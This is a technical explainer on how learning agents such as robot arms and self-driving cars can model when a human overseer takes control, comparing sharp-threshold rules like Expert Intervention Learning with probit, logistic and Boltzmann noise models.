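# Sharp-threshold and noisy probabilistic models of when a human overseer takes control

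## What does a takeover tell a learning agent, and why does it need a model of the overseer?

A person who watches a learning agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, can often take control of it or stop it. That person is the overseer, and taking control or stopping the agent is a takeover (called an "intervention" in most papers). Takeovers prevent immediate damage and also serve as training data. People tend to step in when an agent behaves badly and hold back when it behaves well, so the pattern of takeovers carries information about which behaviour the overseer finds acceptable. To extract that information, the agent needs a model of the overseer, which is an assumption about how the quality of its behaviour affects whether the overseer takes over. Most models in use belong to one of two families. In a sharp-threshold model, the overseer takes over exactly when quality falls below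 a fixed level. In a noisy model, a takeover has some probability at every level of quality, and that probability rises as quality drops.

### A robot arm and a glass jar

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) considers when a person would take over from a household robot that is loading a dishwasher. The owner sits nearby with the controls in hand as the robot's arm swings quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of the countertop. If the jar were plastic, the owner would be less likely to take over, even if the arm moved in exactly the same way, because knocking a plastic jar to the floor would do little harm.

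A few terms make the scene precise. The state is the situation at one instant: the position and speed of the arm, the place of the jar, the material of the jar. An action is the motion the robot makes next. The policy is the robot's rule for picking an action in each state, and it is what training changes. The action value is how well the overseer expects things to go after a given action in a given state; higher is better. The threshold is the action value below which the overseer means to take over. Subtracting one from the other gives the margin:

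m = action value − threshold

A positive margin means the behaviour is acceptable, and a negative margin means it is bad enough for a takeover. Suppose the owner's threshold is 4 on an invented scale from 0 to 10. A fast swing toward the glass jar might have an action value of 1, so m = 1 − 4 = −3. The same swing toward the plastic jar might have a value of 6, so m = 6 − 4 = +2.

Some papers use cost instead of value, which flips the signs. In *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), for instance, the expert takes over when the cost rises above a threshold.

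### What the robot has to learn from

At every time step, Korkmaz and Bıyık's robot stores the state, its own action, the human's action (left empty if the human did nothing) and the next state. Other set-ups store less, such as those with only a stop button, which record whether the human stopped the agent at each step but provide no correction. Spencer and colleagues prove that their method can still find a near-optimal policy for avoiding trouble from that signal alone.

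The margin appears in none of these records, because it exists only in the owner's judgement. Here are four steps of the jar scene, with invented margins filled in:

| Step | Robot's action | Margin (hidden from the robot) | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lifts a plate | +4 | no |
| 2 | swings toward the counter's edge | +1 | no |
| 3 | speeds up, with the jar in its path | −2 | no |
| 4 | keeps going | −3 | yes |

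Step 4 and whatever the owner did next to rescue the jar are the obvious things to learn from, and several well-known methods do so. HG-DAgger, a standard algorithm for learning from takeovers, trains the policy to copy the human's corrections and ignores the rest of the run, which discards most of the data. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and only about 40,000 of the about 200,000 time steps collected were under human control.

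The other steps are evidence too. The owner was watching at steps 1 and 2 and could have taken over but did not, which suggests that the robot's actions were good enough. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes this. A person beside an off switch can press it or do nothing. If the person presses it, the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run; if not, the robot finishes the motion it had begun. Either way, the person has chosen between two futures, and the agent can treat that choice as a preference for one over the other.

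A single non-takeover carries little information, since it fits a margin of +1 as well as a margin of +10. But non-takeovers are numerous, and they cover the ordinary good behaviour that corrections never touch. Spencer and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn under a human expert. Their method learned from the expert's corrections, the steps without a takeover (as good examples) and the steps just before a takeover (as bad ones), while HG-DAgger learned from the corrections alone. HG-DAgger needed less data to stop hitting things, 223 steps of expert control against 311. But its final policy weaved from side to side because it had learned only from emergency swerves. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, against 0.0135 for the fuller method and 0.0114 for the human driver. This was one small car on one corner, and the comparison doesn't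 separate the contribution of the good examples from that of the bad ones. Their theoretical analysis also shows that a policy can copy the expert's recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) go further and get their training signal from the timing of takeovers. Their algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then trains the policy to collect as few penalties as possible. They argue that people can often spot a mistake that they could not correct well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision is not demonstrating good driving, but the timing still indicates that the policy should avoid what it did in the preceding seconds.

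### One takeover, several explanations

All of this assumes that a takeover means the action was bad. Suppose the owner grabs the controls as the arm passes the jar. The robot stores the same entry whether the arm was about to hit the jar, the owner is nervous and would have grabbed the controls even with twice the clearance, the owner was reacting to a lurch two seconds earlier, or the owner's thumb slipped.

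*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses lightning as an extreme case. If lightning shuts a robot down, the robot learns nothing about its plan, because lightning is equally likely to strike whether the plan is good or bad. A shutdown by a person is informative only to the extent that the person's choice depends on how good the plan is. Real overseers fall somewhere between lightning and a perfect judge, and the agent's model of its overseer is in effect a guess about where that overseer falls.

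People take over at different times even when the robot behaves the same way. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels and let each person step in once per run. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the difference must come from the people because they all saw the same runs. An agent that pooled these takeovers and assumed one common threshold would have to conclude that the same behaviour was both acceptable and unacceptable.

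Korkmaz and Bıyık add two more influences. Taking over requires effort, so a person with an awkward controller will intervene less often. In their set-up, the person also has to predict the robot's next action and decide before seeing it, so the owner may take over to prevent a swing that the robot was never going to make.

### Late, missed and spurious takeovers

Takeovers can go wrong in three ways, and each has a definition in terms of the margin.

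A late takeover comes some time after the margin turns negative. For example, the owner might glance at a phone while the arm turns toward the jar, and grab the controls only when the jar is already tipping. The table above shows a milder case, where the margin turned negative at step 3 and the takeover came at step 4. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) attribute delays to distraction, small errors that become visible only once they add up, and growing trust in an agent that has been improving. When people supervised a simulated car, they delayed without being prompted to, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

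Patience complicates the definition. One of Jiang and colleagues' participants waited 10 to 20 seconds whenever the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant who stepped in said afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself. If the action value includes the chance of recovery, a patient overseer's margin stays positive during the wait and the takeover that ends it is on time, but an outside observer can't distinguish this patience from inattention.

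In a missed takeover, the margin is negative but the overseer doesn't take over. For example, the owner has gone to answer the door when the arm clips the jar, which wobbles but stays upright. An agent that reads every non-takeover as approval will count clipping jars as good behaviour. Anyone who watches for long can be expected to miss things. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews experiments going back to 1948 in which people became less likely to detect a brief target the longer they spent on the task. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a driving study in which 75% of participants failed to prevent the car from leaving its lane after the automation switched off without warning. That figure combines drivers who never reacted with drivers who reacted too late.

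A recording that ends without a takeover can also mean that the overseer had not taken over yet. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put drivers in a simulator whose automatic steering began to drift without an alert. Excluding trials in which the driver acted before the drift began, drivers took over before the end of 85.6% of trials. The remaining 14.4% were not all misses, because each trial lasted only 15 seconds and in the mildest failures the car was still some way from the edge of the road when time ran out.

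A spurious takeover happens even though the margin is positive. For example, the arm is moving slowly, well clear of the jar, when the owner's elbow knocks the joystick. In 2.5% of trials in Mole and colleagues' simulator, drivers took over before the steering had begun to drift. That is a rough estimate of the rate among people who are expecting trouble, and we can infer little from it about the rate on a long, quiet drive.

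Many takeovers that look spurious to the engineer are sincere. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee et al., 2018) studies false positives, where a supervisor rescues a robot that would have avoided the obstacle unaided. It attributes them to the supervisor's mental model of how the robot moves, which may underrate how sharply it can turn, and to an extra safety allowance. The supervisor judged the margin to be negative, so the takeover will probably recur in the same place, unlike one caused by a stray elbow. Whether the agent should learn from such a takeover depends on the goal, because it is good evidence of what this overseer will accept but poor evidence of what is physically safe.

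### Likelihood

To choose between explanations, an agent can compare how probable each one makes the data. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the exact sequence had a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the probability was 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. These probabilities are the likelihoods of the two hypotheses, and the data favour the biased coin by a little over two to one.

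In a noisy model, the overseer takes over at each time step with a probability that depends on the margin. Suppose the robot in the table is unsure whether its owner cares about the jar. If the owner does care, suppose the takeover probabilities for the four steps are 0.02, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.95. The owner took over only at the fourth step, so the likelihood is 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.95, about 0.070. If the owner doesn't care, every margin is well above zero and the takeover probability is 0.02 throughout, so the likelihood is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.02, about 0.019. The first hypothesis makes the data nearly four times as likely, so the robot should lean toward it even though the owner was a step late.

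A sharp-threshold rule allows only probabilities of 0 and 1. With the same margins, a caring owner would have had to take over at step 3 and an indifferent owner would never have taken over, so both hypotheses get a likelihood of zero. The agent must either revise the margins so that step 3 counts as acceptable or tolerate some violations of the rule.

The noise scale of a noisy model determines how quickly the probability of takeover rises from near 0 to near 1 as the margin changes. As the noise scale shrinks to zero, the model approaches the sharp-threshold rule. Some noisy models add a lapse rate, a fixed probability that the overseer responds without regard to the margin, which can account for accidental takeovers such as an elbow bumping the joystick.

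### A warning about the letter beta

Many of the papers use the symbol β, with at least three meanings among them. Luo and colleagues use it for the probability, typically 0.95, that the overseer takes over when the robot's action is clearly worse than a reference action. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead use it for the probability that the overseer takes over when the robot is making good progress.

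Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for a noise level, so the human is perfectly rational at zero and presses the switch at random at infinity. Jeon and colleagues use β for a degree of rationality, so the person never errs at infinity. Work on training language models from human preferences follows Jeon and colleagues' convention; *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls β the rationality parameter and notes that standard methods hold it fixed for all feedback. Because "high β" can describe an overseer who almost never errs or one who acts almost at random, it is safer to name the quantity each time, as a takeover probability, a noise scale or a degree of rationality.

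## What does a sharp-threshold rule assume, and how is a value function fitted to it?

In a sharp-threshold model, the overseer takes over exactly when the margin is negative. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues built a complete learning method on this rule, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), in their 2020 conference paper *Learning from Interventions*. Their 2021 journal article, named after the method, added proofs and another experiment.

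### Three assumptions

EIL makes three assumptions about the overseer, whom the papers call the expert:

1. Some pairs of state and action are good enough for the overseer, and together they form a region.
2. While the robot stays inside the region, the overseer does not take over, even if the robot picks actions that the overseer would not have picked.
3. As soon as the robot leaves the region, the overseer takes over and steers it back in.

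The second assumption rules out spurious takeovers, and the third rules out late and missed ones. These assumptions make the robot's problem much easier, because it only needs to know where the edge of the region lies and how to get back across it, rather than the best action everywhere.

The rule dates back to at least 2018, when *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues) described an expert who takes over exactly when the car leaves a "permitted set" of states. *HG-DAgger* adds in a footnote that its method doesn't suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger. A conference reviewer of EIL (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues) thought the third assumption would probably fail with real people, because they are inconsistent and their idea of "good enough" shifts over time. The robot-arm data of Teegavarapu and colleagues also provide some evidence against the form of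 the rule, since the value of the robot's action relative to the best action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments.

### From takeovers to inequalities

EIL uses cost instead of value, so the signs flip. Q(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, B is the threshold, and the margin is m = B − Q(s, a). The robot always picks the lowest-cost action.

EIL's Q is a score fitted to put each action on the correct side of B and to rank the overseer's corrections above the alternatives. Q usually stands for the total reward (or cost) that an agent can expect from some point onward, but EIL's Q doesn't have to predict that total, because the set-up contains no rewards.

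After each run, EIL labels each step by when it happened relative to the takeover. Each label imposes an inequality on Q, with a penalty (a hinge loss) that is zero when the inequality holds and grows linearly with the size of the violation.

| Label | Steps that receive it | Inequality | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | the robot's steps until shortly before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
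| Bad | the robot's last steps before a takeover and, optionally, the overseer's first steps after it | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Corrected | all steps under the overseer's control | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

A step can be both bad and corrected. If the overseer takes control when the jar is already tipping, their action is the best one available, but the situation is still one to avoid.

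The number of steps labelled bad is a setting. Taken literally, the third assumption would make only the last step bad, since the overseer reacts at once. Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps bad in their driving experiments, because the car planned 15 steps (about 3 metres) ahead and had typically been heading for trouble for that long before reaching it. They report that if this number is chosen poorly, performance degrades gradually toward that of HG-DAgger.

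What EIL would ideally minimize is a count of violated inequalities:

violations = (good steps with Q > B) + (bad steps with Q ≤ B) + λ × (alternatives that cost no more than the overseer's correction)

Here λ sets how much the corrections matter relative to the threshold; it was 1 in the driving experiments. A slight change in Q leaves the count the same unless it changes whether some step is counted, in which case the count jumps. The count therefore gives no guidance to a training algorithm that works by small improvements, so EIL minimizes the sum of the hinge losses instead.

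### A sharp assumption with a forgiving fit

In the jar scene, where the owner took over at step 4, setting B = 0 turns the invented margins into true costs of −4, −1, +2 and +3. If the robot labels only step 4 as bad, it labels step 3 as good even though that step's true cost is 2 above the threshold.

Treated as a probability model, the sharp rule gives this record a likelihood of zero under the true cost function, which rules that function out regardless of the other data. Under the hinge loss, the true cost function gets a penalty of 2 for step 3 and none for the other threshold labels, and a better fit on other runs can offset that penalty. If the owner had waited one more step, until the cost was 4 above the threshold, steps 3 and 4 would both have been labeled "good", and the penalty would have been 2 + 3 = 5. So although EIL assumes that the overseer never errs, its fitting method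 tolerates errors.

The fit can tolerate an error without identifying it as one. A cost function that puts step 3 slightly below the threshold has no loss on this run, so the fit will select it over the true cost function unless the losses on other runs favor the true one.

EIL's threshold losses are the logistic model's penalties with the noise removed and the units rescaled. In the logistic model, which the next section explains, the probability of a takeover is 1/(1 + exp(m/s)), where s is the noise scale. The usual penalty for an observed takeover is minus the logarithm of that probability, or log(1 + exp(m/s)). Multiplied by s, this penalty approaches max(0, m), EIL's hinge loss for a bad step, as s shrinks to zero. The same calculation for a non-takeover gives the loss for a good step. Without the rescaling, the penalty for a takeover at a positive margin would grow without limit as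 s shrank, because the sharp rule gives such a takeover zero probability.

### A flat cost function has no loss

Replacing counting with hinge losses allows a constant Q to minimize the loss. Suppose Q(s, a) = B for every state and action. Then Q − B and B − Q are both zero, so good and bad steps add nothing to the loss. All actions have the same Q-value, so corrections add nothing either. The total loss is zero, and no cost function can achieve a lower one.

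This function does very badly by the original count. The driving experiments gave the car 64 possible actions, so a run with 15 bad steps and 10 corrected ones would produce 15 + 10 × 63 = 645 violations with λ = 1. Every bad step is at the threshold instead of above it, and every correction ties with its 63 alternatives. A robot with this cost function would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

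More generally, the losses don't determine the size of the values, and the flat function is the extreme case. Moving all the values of any cost function halfway toward B halves each hinge loss. This makes an imperfect fit to the labels appear better and leaves a perfect fit perfect.

Contradictory labels from an inconsistent overseer make this worse by pushing the fitted value function toward flatness. If the same step is labeled good in one run and bad in another, its two losses add up to the distance between Q and B, which is smallest when Q equals the threshold B. The minimum is at the same point even with nine good labels and one bad one. A conference reviewer raised a similar case, an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The two corrections imply opposite rankings, and the hinge losses are lowest when left and right have equal values.

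This weakness is known in machine learning. EIL's losses have the same shape as the loss of the perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s. In *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins*, Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues (2026) point out that a small perceptron loss doesn't guarantee few mistakes, and that if all weights start at zero, the loss is also zero and training never starts. In a tutorial on loss functions, LeCun (2006) notes that this loss doesn't technically prevent an almost flat function but works pretty well in practice, particularly when the model cannot represent a flat one. The model in EIL's driving experiments could represent one, because its cost function was a weighted sum of features with B = 0, which becomes flat when every weight is zero.

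The starting point is part of what keeps training away from the flat function. Spencer and colleagues started every method from the same "very bad" weights. Bad weights violate many inequalities, which gives the training algorithm something to correct, and an algorithm that moves in small steps can stop as soon as the inequalities hold, without ever reaching zero. A theorem supports this for the perceptron. If some set of weights separates the classes, and the algorithm treats ties as mistakes, it makes only a finite number of mistakes. However, this protection depends on the route the search takes, and an algorithm that found the exact minimum by another route could still return the flat function.

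EIL also keeps the cost function from every round and returns the one that does best on validation. This helps if validation measures how well the robot drives. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues measured how much worse the robot's actions were than the expert's under the expert's own cost function, and a flat function has no advantage on that test. If validation used the hinge losses instead, the flat function would score best.

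A more dependable repair is to require good steps to be at least some distance β below the threshold, bad steps to be at least β above it, and corrections to beat every alternative by at least β. The flat function now incurs a loss of β on every inequality, and the total loss is always at least β times the number of violations, so a small loss does mean few violations. Rachkovskij and colleagues show that this gap raises the maximum number of mistakes during training, though the maximum remains finite. The gap also sets the scale of Q, so the size of the learned values reflects the engineer's choice of β as well as the overseer's judgement.

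### What the theorem promises

A robot's policy determines which situations it gets into, so a policy that looks good on old data can go wrong in places that the data never covered. EIL deals with this by repeating a cycle in which the robot drives, adds the new labelled steps to all the old ones, and refits Q. Spencer and colleagues prove that after N rounds at least one of the N cost functions satisfies

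expected loss on the situations its own driving leads to ≤ ε + γ

where ε is the average loss of the best single cost function, chosen in hindsight, and γ is the average regret, meaning how much worse the robot's successive choices did than that one. The proof is short. The best of the N functions cannot do worse than their average, and the average is at most ε + γ by the definition of regret. With a suitable training rule, γ goes to zero as N grows. The result also holds for the threshold losses alone, which is why a bare stop button is enough in theory.

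In the theorem, "near-optimal" means near the lowest possible hinge loss. If the family of cost functions includes the flat one, ε is zero from the start, and the flat function meets the guarantee even though the robot then picks its actions arbitrarily. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't limit the time the robot spends outside the good-enough region unless the losses include a gap.

The training rule has a related problem. Spencer and colleagues refit Q to all past data in each round, and the regret rate they cite for this requires losses that curve upward everywhere ("strongly convex"). Hinge losses don't qualify because they are made of straight pieces. The usual fix is to add a penalty on the squared weights, but with B = 0 the unique best solution is then all-zero weights, which give a flat function. Online gradient descent, the alternative they mention, works with straight pieces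 and avoids this problem.

### The driving experiments

The experiments are small and several years old, and are best read as the early history of the approach. The cost function of the one-tenth-scale car weighted five terms: leaving the track, path curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle, distance to the planned route, and a constant.

In simulation, the expert was a hand-tuned cost function with the same features. It took over whenever the cost of the car's action exceeded a threshold and handed back control when the cost dropped below it. These conditions were close to ideal for EIL, because the expert followed the sharp rule exactly and the car could in principle have represented the expert's costs perfectly. EIL beat its competitors on both a straight hallway and a right turn, whether the methods were compared at equal numbers of expert steps or equal numbers of total steps.

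Spencer and colleagues then varied the expert's threshold from −1 (strict) to 1 (lax) and compared the results after 200 time steps. Intermediate thresholds gave the best results. A strict expert did much of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while a lax expert gave it too little feedback.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, offer a theoretical reason for such a trade-off. They ask when a teacher should take over, as opposed to when people do, and arrive at another sharp rule: take over when the learner's action is worse than the expert's by more than some amount p. The learner's total shortfall is then at most

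p × H + δ × ε × H²

where H is the number of steps in a run, δ is the share of steps with a takeover, and ε is now the rate at which the trained learner still fails to copy its teacher. Say H = 100 and ε = 0.01. A teacher with p = 0 is always in control, so δ = 1 and the bound is 100. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 it is 10 + 10 = 20. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 it climbs back to 50 + 5 = 55. (The values of δ are invented; in practice they depend on the learner.)

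On the physical car, a human expert supervised the right turn and had instructions to be as consistent as possible. The main baseline was HG-DAgger, a natural choice because it assumes the same takeover rule but trains only on the corrections. In Kelly and colleagues' own test of HG-DAgger, a full-size car had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, while a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test was too short for firm conclusions.

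The right turn gave these results:

| Method | Expert steps before collisions stopped | Total steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness after 24 rounds | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

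At 70 steps per round, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 8 rounds and EIL after 16. HG-DAgger also stayed further from obstacles. EIL was smoother, but smoothness is an incomplete measure, since the smoothest policy in the table kept crashing. One reviewer called the comparison unfair because HG-DAgger had used half as many samples. That objection seems only partly right. The sample counts show how soon each method stopped colliding, while the jerkiness scores come from policies trained for 24 rounds each.

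The stronger argument against HG-DAgger is a small counterexample in the journal article. A robot starts at a junction where going right is harmless, but going left leads to a second junction, where the expert always takes over and demonstrates a left turn. A policy that goes left at both junctions copies the expert perfectly, so HG-DAgger doesn't penalize it, even though it triggers a takeover on every run. EIL's threshold labels do distinguish this policy from one that goes right at the first junction. But Spencer and colleagues score the example by counting violations, and with their hinge losses a flat cost function would also get a perfect score.

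### When the overseer is inconsistent

For the journal article, Spencer and colleagues added a test with a less consistent expert, a neural network trained to play a car-racing video game simplified to three steering positions. The network took over based on the scores it gave to scenes. It often scored similar-looking scenes very differently, so some bad steps were labeled good and some good steps bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger, an older method in which the expert names the right action in every state the robot visits, but then both stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistent scoring, which left the objective without a unique minimum, so the result depended heavily on the starting weights.

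That diagnosis fits the losses, although the minimum was not unique even with a consistent expert, since any perfect fit can shrink toward the threshold and remain perfect. Inconsistency adds a pull toward flatness. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because HG-DAgger also plateaued without using the threshold labels. The expert was a network, so the test doesn't show how much a person's inconsistency would hurt performance.

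In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) adopted EIL's idea that the bad stretch begins shortly before the takeover. They decided against training a general policy this way because average drivers don't intervene consistently enough. Their system adjusts the car's speed only where the driver stepped in, blending the driver's speed with its own. In a simulator study with 43 participants, satisfaction rose and takeovers became less frequent.

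Even a perfectly consistent threshold rule doesn't rank the behaviors it counts as good enough. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft with an overseer that stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed, because hovering and landing were both good enough. The researchers then started from an earlier policy that already contained some information about the task, and changed it only as far as the takeovers required. With that addition, the spacecraft learned to land.

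## How do probit, logistic and Boltzmann models turn a value gap into a chance of takeover?

People break the sharp rule partly because they misjudge. An overseer watching a robot arm roughly estimates how badly the next second could go and compares that estimate with what they will accept. Noisy models keep this comparison but add a random error to the estimate. The distribution of that error determines the formula for the chance of a takeover.

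### A comparison with an error in it

Let m be the true margin. The overseer perceives m + e, where e is a random error that averages zero, and takes over when the perceived margin is negative:

P(takeover) = P(m + e < 0) = P(e < −m)

When the true margin is +1, the overseer takes over only if they underrate the robot by more than one unit. When it is −1, they take over unless they overrate the robot by at least one unit.

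If e follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(takeover) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is the probit model, and σ is its noise scale. As σ shrinks, the model turns into the sharp rule. At a margin of +0.5, the takeover probability is 0.31 with σ = 1, 0.16 with σ = 0.5 and less than one in a million with σ = 0.1. Only at a margin of exactly zero does it stay at one half.

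McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 gave each option its own normal error and assumed that people pick whichever option seems better at that moment. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, so Thurstone's version leads to the same formula. McFadden also points out that the randomness can come from differences between people instead of variation within each person. If a hundred overseers each follow a sharp rule but their thresholds are normally distributed, their pooled takeovers follow a probit curve, even though none of them makes an error. To tell the two cases apart, an agent would have to watch the same person several times in the same situation.

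The error may also have a nonzero mean. If the overseer underrates the robot by b on average, the formula becomes Φ((b − m)/σ), which is also the formula for an unbiased overseer whose threshold is b higher. Takeovers alone therefore can't show whether an overseer underrates the robot or has a higher threshold. The supervisors studied by McPherson and colleagues may have underrated how sharply the robot could turn, but they would look like unbiased supervisors with a higher threshold.

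The units of the margin are also arbitrary. In the lecture notes *Other Choices of Link*, Rodríguez shows that data of this kind determine only the ratio of the margin to the noise, because doubling both σ and every margin leaves every probability unchanged. The usual solution is to set σ to 1, so that margins are measured in units of noise. A fitted margin of 2 then means the behaviour was two standard deviations clear of the threshold. If one overseer's fitted margins are twice another's, the first may care twice as much or may judge twice as precisely.

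Fixing the noise scale removes a weakness of EIL, whose hinge losses are lowest when every action is exactly at the threshold. In a noisy model, a margin of zero everywhere means a takeover probability of one half at every step. A 100-step run then has a likelihood of 0.5¹⁰⁰, and any value function that predicts takeovers better than a coin toss gives a higher one. But if the overseer is perfectly consistent and the fitted margins have the right sign at every step, scaling them all up always makes the predictions more confident and raises the likelihood. Larger margins at a fixed σ are equivalent to less noise, so such data drive the noisy model toward the sharp rule.

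### Where the probit and logistic curves part

If the error follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, the result is the logistic model:

P(takeover) = 1/(1 + exp(m/s))

The standard deviation of a logistic error is s × π/√3, or about 1.81s. A fair comparison with the probit model has to give both errors the same standard deviation. For a standard deviation of 1, that means σ = 1 and s = 0.551:

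| Margin (m) | Sharp rule | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.140 |
| +2 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| +3 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.0043 |
| +4 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0007 |

The two noisy models differ by at most about two percentage points in the middle rows. Rodríguez notes that they tend to give very similar results for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and illustrates this with survey data on contraceptive use, where the deviance, a measure of misfit, was 8.91 for the probit model and 9.14 for the logistic one.

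The probit and logistic models diverge in the tails, because large errors are more common under the logistic distribution. At m = 4 the logistic probability is about 22 times the probit one. Over 10,000 steps at that margin, the probit model predicts 0.3 takeovers and the logistic model predicts 7. To test which model fits better, an engineer would need long stretches of good behaviour that include a few takeovers. Those takeovers are also the most likely to be accidents, such as a slipped thumb, which a lapse rate would account for better than either curve.

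Both curves assume that overrating and underrating the robot by a given amount are equally likely. Rodríguez describes a third curve, the complementary log-log, for errors skewed to one side, and notes that telling these curves apart would take extremely large samples. In practice, modelers often choose a curve for convenience. The logistic formula needs only an exponential, while Φ has no closed form and requires numerical approximation, though modern software does that easily.

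### Taking over as a choice between two futures

The Boltzmann model starts from a choice between options instead of an error in perception. Each option has a value, and the person picks it with probability proportional to exp(value/s). Suppose the overseer can take over, which has value B, or let the robot carry on, which has value Q. Then

P(takeover) = exp(B/s) / (exp(B/s) + exp(Q/s))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(B/s) gives

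P(takeover) = 1/(1 + exp((Q − B)/s))

Since Q − B is the margin, this is the logistic model again, but the threshold B is now the value of taking over. It can therefore naturally change with the consequences of taking over, even when the supervisor's standards stay the same. In Jeon and colleagues' off-switch example, B is the value of the robot staying where it is. Suppose carrying on is worth 2 to the supervisor of a self-driving car, and s = 1. On a quiet street where stopping is worth 4, the margin is −2 and the probability of a takeover is 0.88. On a level crossing where stopping is worth −10, the margin is +12 and the probability is about 0.000006.

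In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this two-option formula to emergency stops and compare stops with other kinds of feedback. In their zero-noise limit, a stop means that the halted run must be worth at least as much as the full one. After five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the fewest reward functions possible and emergency stops left the most. Even with unlimited feedback, stops narrowed the possibilities least, because each one compares only two futures of a particular run.

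The Boltzmann formula can also come from random errors, as long as each option has its own. McFadden reports that independent errors produce the formula exactly when they follow what he calls a Weibull distribution, for which the probability of an error below y is exp(−exp(−y)). Later texts call this an extreme value distribution. One of them, the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), credits McFadden with proving that the formula requires such errors. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) notes that the difference between two of these errors follows a logistic distribution, which links the formula to the logistic model. So the probit and logistic models both describe an overseer who compares two noisy impressions, and they differ only in the distribution of the noise.

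Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model without assuming errors of perception. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's proposal that people accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Taken literally, this is close to a sharp-threshold rule, but Jeon and colleagues assume only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε on average. Many sets of choice probabilities have that average shortfall. The Boltzmann probabilities are the set with the highest entropy, meaning that they build in no other assumption about how the person chooses. A larger ε gives a larger noise scale.

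With only two options, this entropy argument isn't enough to justify a logistic curve, which also assumes that the noise scale stays constant as the stakes change. Suppose one option is better by 2 and ε is 0.2. The person must then pick the worse option 10% of the time. That fixes both probabilities before entropy is considered, and the matching noise scale is 2/ln 9, or 0.91. If the gap grows to 4 and ε stays the same, the person must pick the worse option 5% of the time, and the noise scale becomes 4/ln 19, or 1.36. A logistic curve with its noise scale held at 0.91 would instead give an error rate of 1.2%.

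### A new error at every step

The simplest way to use these models is to apply the formula separately at each time step, and a robot may take ten steps a second. Suppose the margin is +2 throughout and σ = 1, so the takeover probability is 0.023 per step. If the overseer's error is new at every step, the probability of at least one takeover in 100 steps (ten seconds) is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If a single error persists for all 100 steps, the probability is still 2.3%. The fitted noise scale therefore depends on how finely the engineer divides time. Doubling the number of steps per second without adjusting σ doubles the number of takeovers the model predicts.

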